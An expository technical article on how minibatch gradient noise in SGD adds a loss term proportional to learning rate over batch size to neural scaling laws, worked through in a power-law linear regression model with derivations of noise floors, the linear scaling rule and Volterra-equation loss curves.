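# Minibatch gradient noise as an added loss term in neural scaling laws, and its effect on compute-optimal training

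## Minibatch training, compute budgets and the regression model behind the theory

Minibatch gradient noise is the random error in neural-network training that comes from computing each update on a small sample of the data. It leaves the trained network with a somewhat higher loss than training without this error would. Neural scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data, usually have no term for this extra loss. Several groups of theorists, most of them since 2024, have added one and studied how it affects the best batch size, training length and model size.

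### Gradient descent on sampled gradients

A neural network has N adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its loss is the average penalty for its wrong predictions over the whole data distribution. The gradient is the list of N slopes of that loss, one per parameter. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts η times the gradient from the parameters, where η is a small number called the learning rate. Computing the exact gradient takes a lot of compute because it is an average over the whole data distribution, and it has to be recomputed at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses an estimate instead. At each of K steps, it draws a minibatch of B examples, where B is the batch size, and averages the gradients of their losses.

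McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, state the two properties of this estimate that the later theory needs. Its expected value is the true gradient, and its covariance is Σ/B, where Σ is the covariance of the gradient from a single example. The division by B can be derived by considering one component of the gradient. For example i, this component is G + eᵢ, where G is the true value and eᵢ is an error with mean zero. The minibatch average therefore has error (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_B)/B. Squaring this gives B squared errors and B(B − 1) cross products, all divided by B². If the examples are independent, every cross product averages to zero, while each squared error averages to the single-example variance. The expected squared error is therefore B variances divided by B², which equals the single-example variance divided by B. The typical size of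 the error is the square root of this, so making the batch four times as large only halves the error.

The 1/B scaling assumes that examples are drawn independently. McCandlish and colleagues note that for batches drawn without replacement from a fixed set of n examples, the variance is proportional to 1/B − 1/n. This variance is measured around the gradient on the full set, not on the underlying distribution, so it reaches zero when the batch is the whole set. In language models, tokens (words or pieces of words) from the same passage have correlated gradients. This correlation changes Σ, but doubling the number of independent passages still halves the variance.

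The theory mostly assumes one-pass training, which uses every example once. Each minibatch then contains only new examples, its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the true loss, and the amount of data is D = BK.

### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the final losses with the formula

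L(N, D) = E + U/N^u + V/D^v,

now known as the Chinchilla law after the 70-billion-parameter model that they built on the strength of their results. (The letters for the fitted constants are not theirs. They wrote B for the constant called V here, which invites confusion with batch size.) E is the irreducible loss, the level that even an ideal predictor of text could not beat. Everything above it is the excess loss. U/N^u is the part that a perfectly trained network of N parameters would still have, and V/D^v is the cost of stopping after finitely many steps on a finite sample.

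The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a figure and refitted the formula:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The original fitting program stopped too early because the team averaged its fitting error over the runs instead of summing it. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 also inflated the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The old constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter; the new ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla.

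For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the refitted law gives about 0.08 for the size term and 0.075 for the data term. The total excess loss is therefore under 0.16, so an effect of 0.02 would be about an eighth of it.

The formula includes neither batch size nor learning rate. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) criticizes the omission of batch size and proposes a law with a separate term for it. Hoffmann and colleagues report only that they used "well-tested heuristics" to set the batch size. In every run, they lowered the learning rate tenfold over a period matched to the run's length. If minibatch noise raised their final losses, the fit absorbed the increase into U, V and the exponents. The law therefore describes runs tuned about as well as theirs, and it can't predict how much a different batch size would raise the loss.

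### Fixed data and fixed compute

The theory repeatedly uses two budgets. Under a fixed data budget, D = BK is constant, and the choice is how to divide it between batch size B and number of steps K. With 1.4 trillion tokens, a batch of 500,000 tokens allows 2.8 million steps, and a batch of 4 million allows 350,000. Steps have to run one after another, but the examples in a batch can run in parallel on many machines, so training with a larger batch finishes sooner. *Momentum in large-batch training* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this choice as trading sequential updates for hardware parallelism.

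A fixed compute budget C, which is proportional to ND, forces a choice between a larger model and more data. For a language model, C ≈ 6ND operations, because a forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token, and the backward pass that produces the gradient takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. Hoffmann and colleagues checked this approximation against a detailed count for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the two agreed to within 10%. Theory papers usually drop the factor of 6.

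C does not depend on batch size. With N and D fixed, trading batch size against the number of steps leaves the amount of arithmetic unchanged, so any difference in the final loss comes from the training dynamics. A scaling law in N and D alone cannot predict that difference, so it is no help in choosing the batch size.

### A regression problem that stands in for a network

To get at the dynamics, theorists turn to a problem simple enough to solve, linear regression with power-law features. The version below follows Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, with Gaussian features for simplicity. An input is a long list of independent features x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, each with mean zero. The target is a weighted sum of them plus an unpredictable part ε:

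y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ + … + ε.

The variance of ε is σ², the label noise. The model has N weights, w₁ to w_N, and predicts y from the first N features only. Its loss, half the mean squared error, comes to

L = σ²/2 + ½ Σ_(j>N) λⱼθⱼ² + ½ Σ_(j≤N) λⱼ(wⱼ − θⱼ)²,

where λⱼ is the variance of feature j. The pieces line up with Chinchilla's. σ²/2 is irreducible, the sum over missing features is the price of limited size, and the last sum is the part that training can remove.

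Two exponents then specify the regression problem. The feature variances fall with rank j as λⱼ = j^(−q), where the capacity exponent q must exceed 1 to keep the total variance finite as the number of features grows. Each feature's contribution to the target, λⱼθⱼ², falls as j^(−(1 + sq)), where s is the source exponent. Summing the contributions of the features beyond the N-th gives a size term proportional to N^(−sq).

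The exponent s measures how fast the loss falls under exact gradient descent. Each step multiplies the error in weight j by 1 − ηλⱼ, so K steps multiply that feature's share of the loss by about exp(−2λⱼηK). The product ηK (or the sum of the learning rates, if they vary) is the intrinsic time t. By time t, training has learned the features whose variance exceeds roughly 1/t, which are the first t^(1/q) of them. The remaining features contribute a loss proportional to t^(−s). If q = 2 and s = ½, learning the first 10 features takes an intrinsic time of about 100, and learning the first 100 takes about 10,000, for a tenfold drop in the excess loss (in a model wide enough to hold them all). A larger s means the loss falls faster, so the task is easier. Li and colleagues point out that s is a relative measure because the product sq depends only on the target. For the same target, features whose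 variances fall more slowly give a larger s.

Wang and colleagues distinguish two sources of SGD noise in this model. The gradient for weight j from one example is the prediction error times xⱼ. The first source is error in the weights, which makes the prediction error vary from example to example. This variation shrinks as the weights improve. The second source is label noise, which persists throughout training. Even with every weight exactly right and no feature missing, the prediction error is −ε, and the minibatch gradient has variance σ²λⱼ/B. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, set the label noise to zero, but a model of limited size still has some permanent gradient noise, because the part of the target that it cannot represent affects the gradients in the same way as ε.

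Papers differ in which N features they give the model. Li and colleagues mostly use the N largest, as does *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (2026), whereas Paquette and colleagues use N random mixtures of all the features. For s up to 1, Li and colleagues prove that both choices almost always follow the same law up to constant factors. For easier tasks, where s is above 1, the laws can differ. For these tasks, Paquette and colleagues also find that the random mixing adds a term to the loss when q exceeds 1.

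### How far to trust the stand-in

The model is useful mainly because it yields a loss of the Chinchilla shape from explicit assumptions while keeping the noise. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, treat the Chinchilla law as an approximation to the regression loss that omits the variance due to SGD. *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason why this omission does so little harm to the fit. Textbook theory has a variance error that grows with model size, but fits to language models show no such term. Lin, Wu and colleagues prove that in one-pass SGD with a learning rate that halves at regular intervals, this error never outgrows the size and data terms, so it does not appear as a separate term. In their simulations with q = 1.5, the fitted exponents were 0.54 for size and 0.34 for data, close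 to the predicted 0.50 and 0.33. The absence of a noise term from a fitted law is therefore weak evidence that noise was harmless at other batch sizes or without learning-rate decay.

There is also some evidence that the variances follow a power law. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) cites measurements on natural images and text, and *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) cites word frequencies. Li and Maddison cite a power law in the curvatures of the loss of large language models, which is more direct evidence because the λⱼ are exactly the curvatures of the regression model's loss. None of this evidence determines s, and reading s and q directly from the Chinchilla exponents is unreliable. If the data term has exponent s and the size term sq, the refitted values give q ≈ 0.95, just below the permitted range. But the fit is uncertain enough to allow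 q above 1, and this reading assumes a constant batch size and learning rate, which real runs do not keep.

The regression model differs substantially from real network training. Its features are fixed, whereas a network changes its features as it learns. According to *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), feature learning on hard tasks (s below 1) raises the exponent for training time from s to 2s/(1 + s), for example from ½ to ⅔. Results for plain SGD also may not carry over to Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained with AdamW, an adaptive method that rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) partly addresses this by solving the same regression problem for an optimizer that keeps only the sign of each gradient component.

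Language models minimize cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct next token, rather than squared error. Cross-entropy is also roughly quadratic near a minimum, but text is less predictable in some contexts than in others, and a single σ² does not capture this variation. Networks also contain normalization layers, which shrink the effective learning rate as the weights grow. Li and Maddison's model could fit small-batch runs only after they included this effect. Real training is also only approximately one-pass. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens included 3.4 passes over Wikipedia, though Wikipedia made up only 1% of the mix.

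### Symbols in the main papers

The papers use clashing notation. The columns below carry the symbols used here, and each row gives a paper's equivalent.

| Paper | N | D | B | K | η | q | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | M | D | B | K | η | β | s |
| Wang and colleagues | unlimited | D | B | N | η | q | s |
| Paquette and colleagues | d | rB | B | r | γB | 2α | (2α + 2β − 1)/(2α) |
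| Lin and colleagues | M | N | 1 | N | γ | a | 1 − 1/a |
| Li and Maddison | N | D | B, in sequences | K | γ | q | (p − 1)/q |
| McCandlish and colleagues | – | E | B | S | ε | – | – |
| Schaipp | N | D | M, in tokens | K | – | – | – |

Here, "excess" covers everything above the irreducible loss, including the error from limited model size, which Lin and colleagues exclude.

The learning rate of Paquette and colleagues is the entry most likely to mislead. They sum the gradients in a minibatch, whereas most authors average them, so their γ equals η/B. In the notation used here, their stability condition γ(B + 1) < 2 becomes η(1 + 1/B) < 2. The largest stable η therefore rises slightly as the batch grows, even though the largest stable γ falls. Raising B with γ fixed raises η in the same proportion. Li and colleagues also write γ for η/B and call it the effective learning rate.

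## Why minibatch noise adds a loss proportional to learning rate over batch size

SGD with a constant learning rate never settles at the optimum. Each step moves the weights towards their best values but also adds the error of one minibatch gradient. After many steps the two effects balance, and the weights keep fluctuating at a loss somewhat above the minimum. We can calculate this extra loss exactly in the regression model, starting with a single weight.

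### A single weight

Take one weight whose feature has variance λ, and let e be the weight's distance from its best value. Its share of the loss is ½λe², so λ is also the curvature of the loss along this weight. The exact gradient is λe, and a step of gradient descent turns e into (1 − ηλ)e. A minibatch gradient contains an additional error, whose variance at the optimum is λσ²/B, and the step multiplies this error by η. If v is the average of e², one step of SGD changes v to

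(1 − ηλ)²v + η²λσ²/B.

The product of the two parts averages to zero because the new examples are independent of the current weight, so there is no cross term.

The average stops changing when a step removes as much as it adds. A step removes v − (1 − ηλ)²v, which equals ηλ(2 − ηλ)v. Setting this equal to η²λσ²/B gives v = ησ²/(B(2 − ηλ)), and multiplying by λ/2 gives the steady loss

ηλσ²/(2B(2 − ηλ)).

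This is the noise floor for one weight, and it is close to ηλσ²/(4B) when ηλ is small. Doubling η quadruples the variance that each step adds, but it also doubles the rate at which later steps remove it, so the floor only doubles. Doubling B halves the added variance without changing the removal rate, so the floor halves. The floor is therefore proportional to η/B, the per-sample learning rate.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, derive this formula in the noisy quadratic model, one of the two models on which Li and Maddison based their own model. They also show that the loss after k steps is the starting loss times (1 − ηλ)^(2k), plus the floor times 1 − (1 − ηλ)^(2k). The first term is the loss that gradient descent without noise would have after k steps. The second term is the loss added by the noise, which starts at zero and rises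 to the floor.

The ratio η/B determines the loss floor only while η is small compared with 1/λ. When λ = σ² = 1, setting η = 0.1 and B = 10 gives a floor of about 0.0026, and doubling both gives about 0.0028. But η = 1 and B = 100, which have the same ratio of 0.01, give 0.005, twice the small-η value of 0.0025. At η = 1, each step removes all of the weight's existing error and leaves only the error from the latest minibatch. That error has variance 1/100, and the loss is half the variance, or 0.005.

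### All the weights together

In a model with many weights, the floors add up. For small η the total is

(ησ²/4B)(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …).

The sum in brackets is the total variance of the features, which is finite because the capacity exponent q is above 1. If λⱼ = j⁻², the sum is about 1.64 and the floor is about 0.41ησ²/B. The first weight accounts for 61% of the floor and the first ten for 94%, so making the model wider hardly raises it. How much width matters depends on q, however. Zhang and colleagues used λⱼ = 1/j for 10,000 weights, which closely matched the curvatures they estimated for a convolutional network (a type of image model). That sum is about 9.8, and it grows with the logarithm of the number of weights.

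Steep directions contribute most of the loss floor, even though their weights fluctuate no more than the others. For small η, v is close to ησ²/(2B), which does not depend on λ. A weight with a steeper loss receives more noise but also returns to its best value faster, and the two effects cancel. The same fluctuation adds more loss where the curvature is higher.

### Label noise and sampling noise

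The derivation included only label noise, which is all that remains at the optimum. Before that, the errors eⱼ in the weights add to the gradient noise. The mean squared prediction error is then 2E + σ², where E is the part of the excess loss that comes from wrong weights. For Gaussian features, Wang and colleagues calculate that the minibatch gradient for weight j has variance

[(2E + σ²)λⱼ + λⱼ²eⱼ²]/B.

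The final piece is never larger than 2Eλⱼ, so it at most doubles the part due to wrong weights.

Label noise, the part containing σ², sets the floor. The rest is sampling noise, which disappears once the weights are right. The floor is therefore zero at any stable learning rate if the labels are perfectly predictable and the model can represent the target. A larger batch reduces both kinds of noise. In the same least-squares setting, *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features* (2026) finds that a batch of size B divides by B both the label-noise variance and the term through which the current error feeds back into the noise.

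This feedback matters for stability. Label noise leaves an error in the weights, the error makes the gradients noisier, and the noisier gradients leave more error. Suppose that a constant prediction noise of variance σ² would leave a mean squared prediction error of κσ² in the weights. That error acts as further noise and leaves κ²σ², then κ³σ², and so on. Adding up the series and halving it, because the loss is half the squared error, gives the exact floor:

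σ²κ/(2(1 − κ)), with κ = Σⱼ ηλⱼ/(2B − (B + 1)ηλⱼ).

Wang and colleagues prove that training is stable exactly when κ is below 1 and every denominator is positive. Since κ does not contain σ², label noise raises the floor but can't make training diverge. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) had already derived an equivalent formula for the floor. *Exact Risk Curves of signSGD in High-Dimensions* (2024) derives the same floor, σ²κ/(2(1 − κ)), in the limit of many features, where κ simplifies to half the per-sample learning rate times the total feature variance.

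The table gives the floor for one weight with λ = σ² = 1, first from the small-η formula, then with label noise only, and finally with the feedback included.

| η | B | η/B | Small-η formula | Label noise only | With sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0027 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 |
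| 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.0051 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.500 |

Sampling noise barely matters at a ratio of 0.01, but with batches of one example it triples the floor at η = 0.5 and makes it infinite at η = ⅔. Exact gradient descent on the same problem is stable up to η = 2. With many weights and λⱼ = j⁻², the limit for batches of one example is slightly lower, at η ≈ 0.61.

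### Noise and curvature

Both kinds of noise are larger in directions of high curvature, a property known as noise-curvature alignment. In regression, this alignment follows from the form of the gradient. When the input xⱼ varies widely, a small change in weight j changes the predictions a lot, so the loss is steeply curved along that weight. The gradient for that weight is the prediction error times xⱼ, so it also varies widely from example to example.

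No such identity holds for neural networks, but a related argument applies. If a network's predicted probabilities are close to the true ones, the covariance of its single-example gradients is close to its Hessian, the matrix of curvatures. Zhang and colleagues found a close match for a convolutional network and a moderate one for a transformer, the type of network used in language models.

Ziyin and colleagues object to setting the two matrices equal, because a network that fits every training example perfectly has no gradient noise, yet its loss is still curved. For squared error, they derive that the noise covariance near a minimum is about 2L/B times the Hessian, where L is the training loss there. This assumes that the loss is small and about equally large on every example. In the regression model, 2L at the optimum is σ², so the formula again gives λσ²/B. In one-pass training on partly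 unpredictable data, the loss never reaches zero, so the noise doesn't vanish.

The η/B law does not require alignment. Zhang and colleagues' formula allows any single-example gradient variance cⱼ in direction j, and for small η the floor in that direction is ηcⱼ/(4B), whatever the curvature. The total floor is therefore η/(4B) times the total gradient variance of one example. Alignment determines which directions contribute to this total.

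### The continuous-time approximation and the linear scaling rule

The small-η result also follows from treating training as a continuous process in intrinsic time. One unit of intrinsic time contains 1/η steps. Each adds variance η²λσ²/B, so the noise added per unit of time is ηλσ²/B. The average pull of the gradient per unit of time does not depend on η. In the limit of small steps, SGD becomes a stochastic differential equation, which combines a smooth drift with continuous random motion:

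dw = −∇L dt + √(η/B) Σ^(1/2) dW.

Here ∇L is the exact gradient, Σ is the covariance of a single example's gradient, and W is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. For one weight, v changes at the rate −2λv + ηλσ²/B. It settles at ησ²/(2B), giving a loss of exactly ηλσ²/(4B). The approximation therefore has the same effect as replacing 2 − ηλ with 2.

Learning rate and batch size enter this equation only through their ratio, so multiplying both by the same factor leaves it unchanged, as *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) points out. The amount of data needed also stays the same, because the intrinsic time ηK equals (η/B)D. Under this linear scaling rule, doubling the batch size and learning rate together should give the same loss after the same number of examples, in half as many steps.

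*On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) gives another derivation of the rule, without differential equations. If the steps are short, the gradient barely changes from one step to the next, so two steps with batches of B have about the same effect as one step with the combined batch of 2B and twice the learning rate. In the one-weight example with η = 0.1, two steps shrink the error to 0.81 of its original size, and one step at twice the learning rate shrinks it to 0.80. With η = 1, two steps remove the error, whereas the single larger step only reverses its sign. This argument does not require the noise in each step to be Gaussian, and neither does the calculation of the floor, which uses only the mean and variance of the noise.

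According to *How to Scale Hyperparameters as Batch Size Increases*, Alex Krizhevsky argued in 2014 that the learning rate of SGD should grow with the square root of the batch size, but noted that linear scaling worked better in practice. The square-root rule keeps constant the variance of a single update, which is proportional to η²/B, but it doesn't account for a larger batch leaving fewer updates for the same data. The square-root rule does apply to Adam, an adaptive optimizer. *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (2017) recounts how linear scaling cut the training time of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to one hour that year.

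Smith and Le's *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) derived the rule from a stochastic differential equation. It summarized the noise with a noise scale, approximately η/B times the size of the training set. To test the rule, Smith and Le trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10,000/η steps, so that every learning rate got the same intrinsic time. The batch size with the best test accuracy rose in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude.

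That network saw the same images many times, and some noise helped it on new ones. In the regression model with fresh data, noise only raises the loss. So although the experiment is good evidence that η/B controls the strength of the noise, its best batch sizes don't carry over to one-pass training.

### Where the rule fails

Linear scaling has to stop at some batch size, because η cannot grow forever. In Smith and Le's experiment, the best accuracy began to fall once η reached about 3, which they attributed to steps too long for the continuous approximation. Ziyin and colleagues trace this kind of failure to the part of the exact formula's denominator that contains ηλ without a matching 1/B, and so changes when η and B rise together. The steepest directions are affected first. With λⱼ = j⁻² and η = 1, label noise alone gives a floor of 0.67σ²/B, while the small-η formula predicts 0.41σ²/B,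 and almost all of the difference comes from the first weight.

Two runs with the same η/B have nearly the same floor if both learning rates are small, even when the batches are small. Ziyin and colleagues also say that the rule fails at small batch sizes, because the floor contains a correction proportional to 1/B² with no corresponding power of η. But in their own exact solution, the constant that multiplies 1/B² contains the learning rate, so the correction depends on η/B. If B shrinks while η stays fixed, the floor grows faster than η/B, as the last row of the table shows. At a given ratio, the rule is more accurate for a smaller batch, because η is smaller too.

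Their simulations show that the continuous theory is unreliable outside its range of validity. In a one-weight regression with η = 1, it was wrong at almost every batch size, while the exact formula matched the simulations at every batch size. A theory with discrete steps but no sampling noise worked well for large batches but underestimated the fluctuations for small ones.

Experiments with networks show the same upper limit on η. SGD can reach a target loss only if its floor is below the target, which caps η/B. Zhang and colleagues' model therefore predicts that the best constant learning rate rises in proportion to B and then levels off near the stability limit. They found this pattern in two small image classifiers. *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* (2020) kept η/B fixed for larger image classifiers and got consistent error curves up to a threshold. In *On the Computational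 Inefficiency of Large Batch Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018), raising the learning rate with the batch size helped between 256 and 2,048 examples, but a fixed learning rate did better beyond that. At about the same point, steps became so long that the loss no longer followed its local slope, and test accuracy dropped sharply.

These thresholds differ because the batch size at which linear scaling ends depends on the curvature. In the regression model, *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the peak learning rate grow linearly with B until stability caps it at order 1.

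Batch normalization also breaks the rule, because it rescales a network's internal signals using averages over the minibatch, which makes each example's loss depend on the other examples in the batch. *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020) notes that the noise covariance can then differ significantly from Σ/B, especially for very small batches. Layer normalization does not cause this problem because it rescales each example separately.

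## How the SGD loss curve departs from the gradient-descent curve

The noise floor describes the end of training at a constant learning rate. Earlier in training, the loss is well above the floor, and most of it doesn't come from noise. To describe the whole curve, theorists track the noise that each step adds and calculate how much of it remains in the loss at later steps.

### The Volterra equation

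Let X(r) be the excess loss at intrinsic time r. The mean squared prediction error is then 2X(r) + σ², and an SGD step at that moment gives weight j a random error of variance η²λⱼ(2X(r) + σ²)/B. Later steps shrink this error just as gradient descent shrinks any other error in the weight. After a further intrinsic time a, a fraction exp(−2λⱼa) of the variance is left. Multiplying by λⱼ/2 turns variance into loss, and summing over the weights gives what the step still contributes:

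(η²/B) × (X(r) + σ²/2) × m(a), with m(a) = Σ_(j≤N) λⱼ² exp(−2λⱼa).

The function m is the memory kernel. It contains λⱼ twice because a steeper direction receives more noise and because the same error increases the loss more there.

With 1/η steps per unit of intrinsic time, noise enters at the rate (η/B)(X + σ²/2). The excess loss at time t is what gradient descent would have left by then, plus every past injection of noise multiplied by the kernel at its age:

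X(t) = S(t) + (η/B) ∫₀ᵗ m(t − r) [X(r) + σ²/2] dr.

S(t) is the signal term. If all weights start at zero, it equals

S(t) = ½ Σ_(j>N) λⱼθⱼ² + ½ Σ_(j≤N) λⱼθⱼ² exp(−2λⱼt).

The integral is the noise term. Mathematicians call this a Volterra equation, because the unknown function X also appears inside an integral over its own past. It appears there because a higher loss makes the gradients noisier. As Paquette and colleagues remark, a very small learning rate leaves only the first term, which is the gradient-descent curve. (They call S the forcing function, and Li and colleagues call m the forgetting kernel.)

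This derivation treats training as continuous and leaves out a small part of the gradient variance. This omission changes the noise from errors in the weights by at most a factor of two. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2026) gives an exact version for Gaussian features. It replaces the integral with a sum over steps, and each step multiplies the variance in weight j by 1 − 2ηλⱼ + (1 + 1/B)η²λⱼ² instead of exp(−2ηλⱼ). Summing the exact kernel over all ages, including its factor of η²/B, gives κ, which sets the exact floor and must stay below 1 for training to be stable.

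The equation is older than the work on scaling laws. Paquette, Lee and colleagues derived a version in *SGD in the Large* (2021) for least-squares regression, with SGD reusing a fixed data set. They proved that the loss curve of a single run converges to the equation's solution as the numbers of examples and features grow together, so the equation describes individual runs as well as their average. Their equation does not include the batch size. They summed the gradients in each batch and measured time in passes over the data, so keeping their learning rate fixed keeps η/B fixed, as in the linear scaling rule. Their proof covers only batches much smaller than the data set.

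When features are not Gaussian, the noise can depend on more than the variances and the target. Velikanov, Kuznedelev and Yarotsky (2022) show in *A view of mini-batch SGD via generating functions* that these finer details can, in principle, change the loss curve considerably. In practice, an approximation that ignores them predicted the loss well on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image datasets. For MNIST, they measured the curvatures and target coefficients, fitted a power law to each, and calculated that the loss should fall roughly as t^(−0.25). Training with batch sizes of 10 and 100 agreed with this prediction.

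### Why exponentials add up to power laws

The loss in any single weight falls exponentially, yet the total falls as a power law because different weights have very different rates. Take q = 2, so that λⱼ = j⁻². At age 10, noise in the first weight has lost all but about two billionths of its variance, while noise in the tenth weight still has 82%. The noise that survives to age a is mostly in features with variance below about 1/a, which are those beyond rank a^(1/q). Summing λⱼ² = j^(−2q) over these features gives

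m(a) ∝ a^(−(2 − 1/q)).

For q = 2 the exponent is 1.5, and the kernel falls from 1.08 at the start to about 0.005 at age 10 and 0.00016 at age 100. The same argument applied to λⱼθⱼ² gives the t^(−s) decay of the signal term. Both power laws hold until t ≈ N^q, when training reaches the slowest feature in the model. After that, the kernel falls exponentially and the signal term stays at the size term N^(−sq).

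Individual features do not have to follow a power law for this to happen. Wang, Liu and Chen prove that only cumulative totals matter. The total for the signal is the target's share in all features with variance below 1/t, and the total for the kernel is the sum of λⱼ² over the same features. Suppose the variances fall exponentially as e^(−j), and the contributions to the target as e^(−j/2). By time t, training has learned roughly the first ln t features, and the rest contribute a loss proportional to t^(−1/2). The power-law assumption in the regression model is therefore less restrictive than it looks.

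### The law for a constant learning rate

The Volterra equation has the loss on both sides, but repeated substitution solves it. The first round adds the noise caused directly by the labels and by the signal not yet learned. The second adds the noise caused by that noise, and so on. Li and colleagues show that if η/B is small, all later rounds together add at most a constant multiple of the first.

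Their proof uses the slow decay of the kernel. In the second round, noise enters at one moment, raises the loss, and thereby causes a second injection, whose effect is still present at time t. Two delays add up to the total age a, so at least one of them is a/2 or longer. The combined effect is therefore at most about m(a/2) times a constant. For a power law, m(a/2) is itself only a constant multiple of m(a), so the second round fades at the same rate as the first. (For an exponential kernel, m(a/2) would become far larger than m(a), and this argument would fail.) Up to constant factors, the solution is

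X(t) ≍ S(t) + (η/B) ∫₀ᵗ m(t − r) [S(r) + σ²] dr.

At a constant learning rate and batch size, label noise contributes (η/B)σ² times the integral of m from 0 to t. Since q is above 1, the kernel's exponent 2 − 1/q is also above 1, and the integral approaches a finite limit. That limit is ½(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …), and restoring the factor of ½ on σ² gives the noise floor of the previous section. For q = 2, the integral reaches 88% of its limit by t = 10 and 96% by t = 100, so the label noise term is nearly constant after the first part of training. The noise from S(r) fades as the weights improve, and label noise soon exceeds it.

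Li and colleagues thereby obtain the constant-rate law

X ≍ N^(−sq) + (ηK)^(−s) + σ²η/B.

The first two terms correspond to the size and data terms of the Chinchilla law, and the third is new. The law is proved for every positive s, provided that η/B is small, label noise is not close to zero, and training lasts at least about one unit of intrinsic time. For a fixed amount of data, raising the per-sample learning rate makes the model learn the signal faster but also raises the floor.

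### When SGD leaves the gradient-descent curve

SGD follows gradient descent closely while the second term is much larger than the third. The two are equal when (ηK)^(−s) = σ²η/B, which gives a crossover at step

K = (1/η) × (B/(ησ²))^(1/s).

With s = 1, σ² = 1, η = 0.1 and B = 100, the crossover comes at step 10,000, or after a million examples. Halving η moves it to step 40,000, and doubling B moves it to step 20,000. Either change raises the data needed to four million examples, because that amount depends on η and B only through their ratio. The task, through s, matters even more. With s = ½ and the original settings, gradient descent is so slow that the crossover doesn't come until step 10 million. With s = 2, it comes after about 300 steps.

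These figures leave out constant factors, which can be calculated from the formulas for S and m. With those factors included, for q = 2 and s = 1, the signal term of a very wide model is close to 1/(8t), the floor is 0.00041, and the crossover comes near step 3,000. The table gives the excess loss in thousandths when label noise is the only noise.

| Step | Intrinsic time | Gradient descent | Noise term | SGD |
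|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 12.500 | 0.362 | 12.862 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.250 | 0.396 | 1.646 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 0.417 | 0.402 | 0.819 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.125 | 0.406 | 0.531 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 0.042 | 0.408 | 0.450 |

The noise term is already near its final value at step 100 but is only 3% of the total. It becomes visible later because the signal term shrinks. Between steps 10,000 and 30,000, excess loss falls by two-thirds under gradient descent but by only 15% under SGD.

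A small model may never show the crossover. If N^(−sq) is larger than σ²η/B, the loss levels off at the size term while the noise is still a minor part of it. With the values above and constants left out, this happens below about 32 features. SGD and gradient descent can therefore look identical in a short run or a small model, even though noise at the same η/B would dominate the loss of a larger model trained for longer.

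### Training without label noise

If σ² is zero, all gradient noise comes from the model's errors. The noise term is then (η/B) times the integral of m(t − r)S(r), which has two main parts. Noise injected recently contributes an amount proportional to S(t), because the unlearned signal determines how noisy the current gradients are. This part falls as fast as the signal, so it only changes the constant in front of S(t). Noise injected early in training, when the errors were large, contributes an amount proportional to m(t), which falls as t^(−(2 − 1/q)) however quickly the signal is learned.

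There is then no separate floor. In a model of limited size, the missing features still cause permanent noise, but for small η/B this noise adds only a small fraction of the size term to the loss. SGD can still change the rate of decay. If s is at most 2 − 1/q, SGD has the same exponent as gradient descent. For easier tasks, which have larger s, noise from early training eventually dominates and the loss falls with the kernel's exponent. For example, when q = 2 and s = 2, the loss falls as t^(−2) under gradient descent but eventually only as t^(−1.5) under SGD.

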